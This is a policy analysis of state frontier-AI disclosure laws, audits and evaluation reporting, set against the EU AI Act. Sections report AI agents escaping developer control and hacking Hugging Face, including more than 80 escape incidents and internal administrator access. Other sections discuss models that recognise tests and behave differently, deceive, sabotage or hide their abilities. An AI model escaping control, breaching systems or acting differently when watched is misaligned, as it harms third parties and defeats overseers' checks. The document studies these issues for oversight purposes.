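| Published by the company | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted audit report |
| Sent to the state | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks of in-house use every three months | The same, plus ownership and contact details | The same as New York, plus the redacted audit report |
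| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |

Law firms disagree about when the Illinois law takes effect. Cooley gives 1 January 2028, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027, with some duties following a year later. The Act has no general effective date, but from 1 January 2027 it bars large developers from operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they have registered with the state.

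California and New York require identical frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the Illinois text is nearly the same. A large developer must review its framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new text with a justification. This rule would not stop the silent revisions that Zhu found, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing every change.

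A developer below the revenue threshold has to report little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and contact details when it releases a new model. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card containing this information is enough. New York and Illinois set no minimum level of detail for the summaries, though Illinois calls for them in a machine-readable format to make the claims easier to check.

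These laws all concern catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone make weapons or carrying out cyberattacks autonomously. A company could comply without publishing anything about bias, energy use, privacy or data labellers' pay. The laws therefore don't address most of the gaps that Reuel and colleagues documented.

The laws add most for models that companies use only internally. Outsiders can otherwise learn almost nothing about these models, but the state now gets regular summaries of the risks. The public doesn't see the summaries, because New York and Illinois exempt them from freedom of information laws. The state gets only the company's summary of its own assessment. New York's new oversight office, part of the Department of Financial Services, may be able to ask for more, because it can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements.

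The penalties are small relative to these companies' revenue. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would pay at most 0.005% of it for a first violation in New York, while the EU can fine a company up to 3%. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties, so a user or campaign group that spots a violation has to persuade that office to act.

### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a broader and stricter AI safety bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in part in a California State Assembly committee analysis, Newsom objected to a solution not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened the expert group that wrote the 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A month after the report appeared, Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow its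 recommendations. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the bill as building on the report's "trust, but verify" approach.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives the fullest recent explanation of that approach. It starts from an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers regulate early, they may lock in rules that don't work, because AI changes so fast, but if they wait until the risks are clear, people may already have suffered serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that lawmakers can use later.

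Companies act first in this scheme because they have much of the expertise. They design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. SB 53 provides for some of the later steps. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year. The state's Department of Technology is to recommend updates to the law each year, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). New York will start similar yearly reports in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

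This justification for mandatory disclosure differs from the one in the five claims, where officials need the evidence to decide how to treat a particular model. It implies that a disclosure law could be worth having even if it didn't change how companies treat today's models, provided that lawmakers learned enough from it to write a better law. That makes the law easier to defend against the complaint that it is weak. It also makes claim 5 more important, because a law meant mainly to produce evidence fails if the evidence is poor.

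Others on both sides of the debate accept part of this reasoning. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's legislators went further and wrote claim 3 into their law, finding that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily but that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient".

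California's SB 53 does little to verify what developers disclose. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed the audits in response to opposition and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. California can punish a company for a false statement, and the law protects employees who report one, but it doesn't provide for inspections to check whether statements are true.

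Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment, and more information about serious incidents. They aren't neutral, since their lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the 2025 report that proposed California's approach. Stanford Law School is less satisfied. Its *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 on ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment.

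### What SB 53 produced in its first year

Companies did publish the documents. Anthropic, for example, issued a framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, separate from its existing safety policy. Readers can now hold the company to a text that the state can enforce. But the law leaves some doubt about whether promises that appear only in the older policy are binding, since a company could argue that only the framework it wrote for the law is.

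The public can't yet see what companies reported in confidence. The first state summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027, and it will be anonymised, so readers may not be able to tell which company had which problem.

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of violating the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute.

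The framework calls for special safeguards meant to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said requires them only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Citing proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability.

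OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

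Whoever is right, public disclosure let the Midas Project compare OpenAI's promise with the company's account of what it did. But the group could not settle the question, because the answer depends partly on how autonomous the model was, and OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. OpenAI's test data and its experts' deliberations would help, but an outsider can't demand them.

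The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The office doesn't appear to have brought any case under SB 53 in the law's first year. That could mean that companies mostly complied, that officials lacked the evidence to prove otherwise, or that a new law takes time to enforce. Wiener said in February that it was too early to judge the law's effectiveness.

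### The attack that nobody had to report

SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face attack in July because, the state said, it didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned about it because OpenAI announced it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later.

The definitions in the New York and Illinois laws show how high such a threshold can be. They count four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident":

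- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which in these laws means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

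If a company's agents broke into a hospital and copied a million patient records without hurting anyone, only the last item could apply, and the company could argue that the agents hadn't deceived anyone or that the risk of a catastrophe hadn't increased. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter, but it applies only to incidents that companies have to report. Because New York amended its law to match California's more closely, the deadline wouldn't necessarily have brought the July attack to officials' attention.

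California found out more by using its general powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena in early autumn and sued in November. The figure of 80 incidents in Bonta's statement is better supported than the usual allegation in a lawsuit. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint takes it from the company's own account to the attorney general's office, which counted more than 80 cases of agents escaping OpenAI's control during tests. Not all were cyberattacks on outsiders.

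The lawsuit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, not violations of SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The state may count violations differently. It also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

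Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about the attacks despite a state investigation, so the scope of the problem remains unknown (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint as blaming the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

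OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the agency that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and cooperated with the attorney general's office. He also told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

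The episode weakens the case for SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. The year's most important incident came to light through a voluntary announcement, and the company told the state about the others outside the law's reporting system. But a mandate with a broader definition of an incident would have covered the attack. Wiener drew a similar lesson, telling Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

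### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, a requirement California dropped. A company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result.

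The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the law. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and the reasons for them, and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

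If this duty had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have investigated the part of the dispute that the Midas Project couldn't. Internal documents might show that OpenAI's staff had always read the safeguards clause the way the company now does, or that they expected to need the safeguards until the release date approached. In the second case, the auditor would have to report a departure from the framework. Either finding would be more informative than press statements, although an annual audit could come many months after the release.

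An auditor who reads the internal records might also find the unpublished fifth uplift study in the earlier example, but the company may not have broken the law by leaving it out. Illinois requires summaries of assessments conducted "pursuant to" the company's framework, and the company could say that the fifth study was separate research. The auditor could still ask whether the published report was misleading, which the law prohibits unless the company acted reasonably and in good faith.

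The Illinois agency and attorney general receive the report with redactions, even if they ask for access. If a company removed most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment, officials would have to rely on the auditor's judgement much as the public does. The law exempts any unredacted copy officials hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps in an investigation.

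The audit covers compliance only with the section on frameworks, reports and truthful statements, although Cooley describes it as covering the whole Act. The duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor would check whether the company follows its own procedures for identifying incidents, but the law doesn't explicitly require the auditor to check that the company told the state about each one.

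### What an audit of a company's own policy can't show

An auditor compares what a company did with what it promised, so the audit can't be stricter than the promise. If the company in the earlier example defines "substantial" help with a weapon as tripling novices' success rate and measures a doubling, the auditor can only confirm that the company ran the study, recorded the result correctly and applied its own rule. The company passes, even if a biosecurity expert would find a doubling alarming.

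Poor tests raise the same problem. In OpenAI's case, an auditor could verify that the proxy tests took place and that the experts agreed with the conclusion. But the auditor would lack a reliable way to measure long-range autonomy if nobody has developed one. Finding out whether the model could work alone for days would mean evaluating it, which the Illinois law doesn't require the auditor to do.

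Audits may also discourage companies from making specific promises. A company that promises to pause development at a certain score can fail an audit, while one that uses the "may consider" wording that Stelling and colleagues found will almost certainly pass. Once an auditor checks every commitment, and a violation can cost up to $3 million, a company's lawyers have more reason to prefer the vague wording. New York tries to discourage this by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and its oversight office could use its rulemaking power to define what counts as detail.

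Cooley tells clients that the audits can demonstrate compliance and catch weaknesses early, but warns that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It recommends reviewing the role of legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. A company following this advice might route sensitive discussions through its lawyers before the auditor arrives.

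Good auditors may also be scarce. Illinois requires auditors to have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and few organisations outside the companies have that. California is trying to increase the supply without making audits compulsory. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary framework for independent organisations to assess AI models from January, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored it. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. If these laws work, companies covered by Illinois's audit duty could have more qualified auditors available by 2028.

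Employees can report some of what auditors miss. Illinois bars companies from retaliating against staff who tell the state about a violation or a serious danger. The strongest protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, but the Act also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith. Companies must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

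### Changing the state laws

In August, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company had opposed SB 53 before it passed, and it was the first major lab to call for changes to it.

Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's definition of such an incident, which covers conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants the law to require better protection against models that get around a developer's own security.

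Companies can't report what they haven't noticed. The European Commission has already met this problem, and a monitoring duty would address it. The proposed definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not every loss of control, because the victim has to be a third party. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company, which would fall outside the definition. The quoted wording also concerns only monitoring and doesn't state that the company must tell anyone what it finds.

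California could also bring back compulsory audits. In February Wiener predicted that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A Massachusetts Senate provision on independent evaluation was still pending in December 2026. An evaluator can answer the question an audit leaves open by testing the model, without having to accept the company's threshold or choice of tests.

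### A national law

The companies covered by these laws operate nationwide, and there is support for a single federal rule. Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard, and OpenAI has suggested that state laws could become the blueprint for one. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 discouraging state regulation of AI in favour of a uniform national policy. Wiener called it "outrageous" to block the states while Congress does nothing.

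Proposed federal laws include the House's FRONTIER Act and a draft bill by Anthropic. Neither had become law by December 2026, nor had Australia's proposed law. A federal law could replace the state laws if Congress expressly overrode them. Without an override clause, the states have decided for themselves when complying with federal requirements is enough to satisfy their own laws.

New York's office can accept a federal incident-reporting requirement in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. A company that uses this option must send the state a copy of each report, and it must still publish its framework and model reports under state law.

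Illinois would let a company satisfy its whole Act through federal rules, but on stricter conditions. The federal rules must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, set incident-reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, and require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. A federal law modelled on California's SB 53 alone would not meet these conditions because SB 53 does not require audits. Companies would therefore still need an annual audit under Illinois law even if Congress adopted California's approach nationwide.

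## Whether required disclosure produces usable evidence

Claim 5 was that mandated disclosure would supply the missing evidence in a usable form. The EU and several US states now require some disclosure, so the claim can be judged against actual requirements. Those requirements may leave out a subject, produce reports that readers can't interpret, go unenforced, or discourage developers from running tests.

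### What the duties cover

The table shows how the EU's AI Act and the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models treat the main kinds of evidence that developers hold.

| Evidence | EU AI Act | US state laws | What no duty reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for catastrophic risk | Documentation on request, and full model reports from companies that follow the Code of Practice | Published summaries | Full results for the public |
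| List of every test the developer ran | The AI Office can ask for it | Illinois auditors may find it | A duty to hand it over unasked |
| In-house models | Unclear, because the Act exempts research before a model goes on the market | Confidential summaries of the risks every three months | Public information about particular in-house models |
| Bias and privacy tests | Results in the technical documentation, on request | Nothing | Publication of results for general-purpose models |
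| Energy use | Known or estimated figure, on request | Nothing | The data centre's location, and a public figure for each model |
| Training data | Public summary, with more detail on request | Nothing | A way to check whether a particular work is in the data |
| Data labellers' pay | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |

Labour is the only subject that no disclosure duty covers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists protection for data workers among the aims that generative AI legislation has yet to take up. A 2010 California law provides a precedent by requiring retailers and manufacturers to disclose their standards on slavery and trafficking in their supply chains. But officials would have to rely on complaints from workers or contractors to catch false wage figures.

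EU officials get the evidence on bias and energy only if they ask for it, and there is no public sign that any have. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted or personal material.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether they have tried to break their own safeguards on in-house models, and what they found. They expect developers to be reluctant to share results that point to weak protection. An official who reads only the developer's confidential summary may not notice if those results are left out.

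### What a compliant report can leave out

The state laws require summaries of a developer's assessments, and a summary can be accurate without giving readers enough detail to judge the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a more demanding reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover the threat that a test concerns, how testers built and graded it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, the scores, the comparison with human experts, and the developer's conclusions. The team consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies, and found that developers could meet many of the criteria in a few sentences.

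*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports dated from spring 2025, before the standard appeared and before the EU and state laws applied, and were among the most detailed then available. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. No report gave an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or the result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

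The researchers had helped write the standard they were applying, which may have made them strict, although they invited the companies to dispute their judgments. The omissions also had practical effects. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not how dangerous it might be. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

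STREAM grades how well a developer reports an evaluation, not how good the evaluation is. A developer could get full marks for a badly flawed evaluation, as long as it disclosed enough for an expert to spot the flaws. That disclosure is still useful to an AI Office with experts on its staff, but much less useful to a hospital's purchasing department.

A developer can also make a disclosed document hard to check by changing it. Anthropic's safety framework for the California law comes with a list of changes covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from its site, so readers can't verify the listed changes. Zhu also found nine cases in which companies had replaced a policy document with altered text under the same label or at the same address, without a new version number.

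Zhu proposes a legal duty to list every change to a commitment, which goes further than California's duty to justify revisions. Lawmakers could require a similar list of the tests a developer ran.

### Audit cards and evaluation cards

Two proposals address what should accompany a result. The first is the audit card, which Staufer and colleagues designed for formal evaluations by developers or outsiders. Testers would justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings. They would also report:

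- who they are, and what expertise they have
- what they tested, and when the result will be out of date
- how they tested it
- what access, time and computing power they had
- how the sponsor chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work.

None of the 20 reports in the study explained when its results would become out of date, and only seven specified the testers' resources. Governments hadn't asked for much more. Of 21 laws, policies and other guidance documents, two called for reports to disclose the testers' access and resources, and eight called for details about the integrity of the process, such as conflicts of interest. Of the six national or regional regulations, only the EU's AI Act, together with a draft of its Code of Practice, covered every item on the card. The study came out in April 2025, before California and New York passed their laws.

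*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combines information about a benchmark, the run and the model into one record, and flags what is missing. The record shows whether someone could repeat the test, how fully the benchmark's designers documented it, whether the developer or an outsider produced the score, and whether other people's scores agree. It also identifies which test a score refers to. For instance, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to a set called MATH-500, and MATH contains several subjects of differing difficulty.

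The researchers built records for about 102,000 results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and the maximum length of its answers. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings on average and developers supplied none. The researchers collected results through automated tools and leaderboards, which may miss settings that a developer mentions deep in a technical paper. Even if developers disclose more than the records show, regulators would usually have to ask for more information before they could check a published score.

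Independent checks are rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 groups of results that several organisations had reported, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Many of these differences probably come from different evaluation settings, but readers can't tell if nobody reports the settings.

### One result, rewritten

The question format used in OpenAI's report hid o3's improvement over an older model, o1, on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Both models scored 59% when choosing a single answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which models must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

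A developer following both STREAM and the audit card could have reported those scores as shown below. The parts in italics are invented to show the kind of detail readers need.

> The test measures whether a model can troubleshoot virology protocols, because *a novice trying to grow a dangerous virus would need that help*. The developer ran the new model *without its safeguards* on *all 300 questions* and let it choose one answer to each. It scored 59% *(95% confidence interval 53–65%)*, the same as its predecessor. This format may be too easy to separate the two models. When they had to identify every correct answer, the new model scored 44% and its predecessor 35%. *Before testing, the developer decided that only a score below 25% in the harder format would rule out expert-level help, so this result does not rule it out. The developer's own staff ran the test in four days, and an outside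 biologist reviewed the conclusions for a fixed fee.*

OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation in the o3 report, because SecureBio published it afterward. The later results also came from a slightly different set of questions. But OpenAI could have warned that the single-answer format might be too easy. It did explain a similar change to another test in the same report.

The invented passage about the 25% threshold matters most to a regulator. A developer that commits to a threshold before testing can't decide after a worrying result that the test didn't mean much. None of the laws now in force sets such a threshold.

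### Models that recognise tests

A developer can report a test in full and still mislead readers if the model behaved differently because it detected the test. Volkswagen designed its diesel cars to do this, so they ran more cleanly in emissions tests than on the road. A language model might do the same without its developer intending or knowing it.

Current models are good at telling tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could sort 746 transcripts into evaluations and ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time. In each of the closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

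A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think unprompted about being tested, or behave differently as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But when other researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising tests, models' safety-related behaviour changed. Li and colleagues also point out that models may recognise a test without saying so, so counting how often they mention it gives only a minimum for how often they recognise one.

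Evaluators already treat a model's awareness that it is being tested as a reason to doubt their results. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model so often remarked that it was being tested (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026)). Required disclosure could make such refusals public and oblige developers to report how often a model mentioned the test, but it couldn't produce the missing assessment.

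Access to the model would help evaluators more than the developer's disclosures. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal signals until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Outsiders can't do this to a closed model through a chat window. The European Commission could seek the access it needs under the AI Act, while California's regulators could only read the developer's account.

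### Three gaps in transparency laws

Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in laws that require AI developers to disclose their training data. They illustrate the problem using the example of US food labels, which inspired many transparency proposals. Their paper analyses policy and doesn't measure the effects of any AI law, so it is an open question whether the same problems affect evaluation results.

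The first fallacy is a specification gap, in which the law requires disclosure of information that can't achieve the law's aim. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book needs some way to search the dataset. The EU and California require only general descriptions of the data, so she can't find out from them.

Evaluation laws have the same problem. SB 53 lets a company choose a weak test of whether its model would help a novice make a weapon, and none of the state laws requires disclosures that would show a hospital whether a chatbot gives worse advice to patients who write in a dialect.

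Shen and colleagues call the second fallacy an enforcement gap. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's AB 2013 may be even harder to enforce. It doesn't assign enforcement to any particular agency, and Shen and colleagues expect officials to rely on the state's general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. For a company that trained on copyrighted books, breaking the law may be cheaper than the lawsuits that compliance could bring.

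This gap is narrower for evaluation results. The frontier laws name an enforcer, and a score is easier to check than a statement about data. Officials who have the same model, questions and settings can rerun a test, but they can't tell from a model's answers whether its developer had permission to use personal data. US states can't demand access to the model, so this advantage is largely theoretical there. EU officials would first need the test settings, which developers usually leave out.

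The third fallacy is the impact gap, in which accurate disclosure changes nobody's behaviour. Shen and colleagues note that US home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which haven't stopped predatory lending. Customers who understand a disclosure may have nowhere else to go if every developer trains on similar web data. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose. After sesame became a labelled allergen in the US, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting is less risky for producers. An AI developer might similarly attach the same severe warning to every model, which would protect the company without helping officials tell the models apart.

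The impact gap is a serious problem if the public is supposed to act on evaluation results. It matters less for a regulator that can restrict a model, which doesn't need customers to change their minds. But officials have to understand the reports. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that auditors currently use the reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers lack the time and technical background to read them closely.

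Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers design disclosure for journalists, academics and non-profits who can interpret it for others. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is an example of how this could work, since few ordinary customers would have compared OpenAI's framework with its report.

### A reason not to look

Requiring companies to disclose what they find may discourage them from looking. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this effect formally in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, firms don't know how harmful their products are but can pay to find out. When disclosure is voluntary, testing carries little risk, because a firm with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never tested. Mandatory disclosure removes that option, so testing is worth less to firms and fewer of them do it.

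The earlier example shows how large the effect can be. In it, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If half of developers have tested their models and disclosure is voluntary, a developer that discloses nothing sells its model for about 0.41.

A developer that runs a test can publish any result above 0.41 and hide the rest. Its average price is then:

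0.41 + (1 − 0.41)² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.59

The test raises the expected price by about 0.17, so the developer will pay up to that much for it.

If the law requires every developer to publish whatever it finds, buyers know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they pay for average quality, 0.5. A developer that tests gets a price equal to its model's true quality, which also averages 0.5. Testing doesn't raise the expected price, so a developer that cares only about price won't pay for a test. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a test keeps some value under a disclosure duty because firms can adjust their prices to what they learn, but it is worth less than under voluntary disclosure.

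Polinsky and Shavell conclude that a duty to disclose can be better or worse than no duty, depending on which of two effects is larger. Buyers benefit from the duty when firms already have the information, but they may lose if firms stop gathering it.

The argument also depends on who is deciding whether to test. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who may keep silent have a stronger incentive to gather information than is good for society, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. Buyers, however, may need the freedom to stay silent. A collector who has to tell the owner that a painting is valuable before buying it has little reason to learn about art. AI developers are sellers, so Shavell's paper supports a mandate.

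The model leaves out other reasons AI developers have to test, such as learning what their AI systems can do in order to improve them. Required disclosure probably discourages testing most for social effects such as bias and privacy, which companies have less commercial reason to test.

One way around the problem is strict liability, which makes a firm pay for any harm its product causes, even if the firm was careful. Buyers then don't need to know the risk, because they will be compensated. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms under strict liability include the expected harm in their prices, and making disclosure compulsory changes nothing. Strict liability would work poorly for the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address, since a company might be unable to pay for thousands of deaths.

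Safe harbours would reduce the penalties companies face when they find bad news and report it in good faith. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants saw them as a way to encourage early warnings.

### Requiring the test as well

The most direct reply to Polinsky and Shavell is that a law can require testing as well as disclosure. They accept this in principle, writing that compulsory disclosure would be the right rule if governments could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. A firm can follow testing rules exactly and still not know about an obvious danger. US law requires bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. It requires mattress makers to test how their products withstand a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

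AI laws require tests to differing degrees:

- The EU requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and from December 2027 it will also require testing of high-risk systems.
- For other general-purpose models, the EU requires documentation of testing but has no comparable duty to look for dangers.
- California, New York and Illinois require large developers to run only the tests that they promise in their own frameworks.
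- None of these laws requires developers of general-purpose models to run a specific test for bias or for leaks of personal data.

The gap is therefore widest for the subjects on which Polinsky and Shavell's argument is strongest. A law that only required developers to publish their bias results would penalise those that test, since the others would have nothing to publish. Energy use is easier to cover because the EU accepts an estimate where the developer has no measured figure, so a company can't avoid the duty by not measuring.

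A law that names a test also gives developers a target to optimise for. Publishing the test's questions could make this worse, because developers could train on them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explored this by simulating the market for AI models over 40 rounds, with six developers, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, funders and the media. It compared benchmarks whose questions and weighting were public with ones that kept them secret. Secrecy brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few.

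The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of a disclosure mandate, because it varied only how the evaluator designed its benchmarks. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. It does suggest that lawmakers should distinguish between disclosing results and disclosing test questions. STREAM already makes this distinction by asking for a single example question and letting developers remove dangerous details.

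### Restaurants, consumer forms and clinical trials

Other fields have decades of experience with compulsory disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change, with the rest of California as a control for admissions. Hygiene scores rose, customers began to respond to them, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

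Restaurant hygiene grading became a standard example of successful disclosure, but later work casts doubt on its health benefit. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the case with more hospital data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They attributed the apparent improvement largely to a salmonella outbreak in southern California before grading began, and found no evidence that grading had reduced illness.

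Restaurant hygiene grades should be more effective than AI disclosure. A government inspector checks every restaurant against the same list, and a diner who sees a C can eat next door. AI developers choose most of their own tests and publish the results in long documents. If even grades posted in restaurant windows had little effect on health, system cards are unlikely to protect the public through customers' choices. The closest parallel in AI would be a regulator that runs the same tests on every model and publishes the scores.

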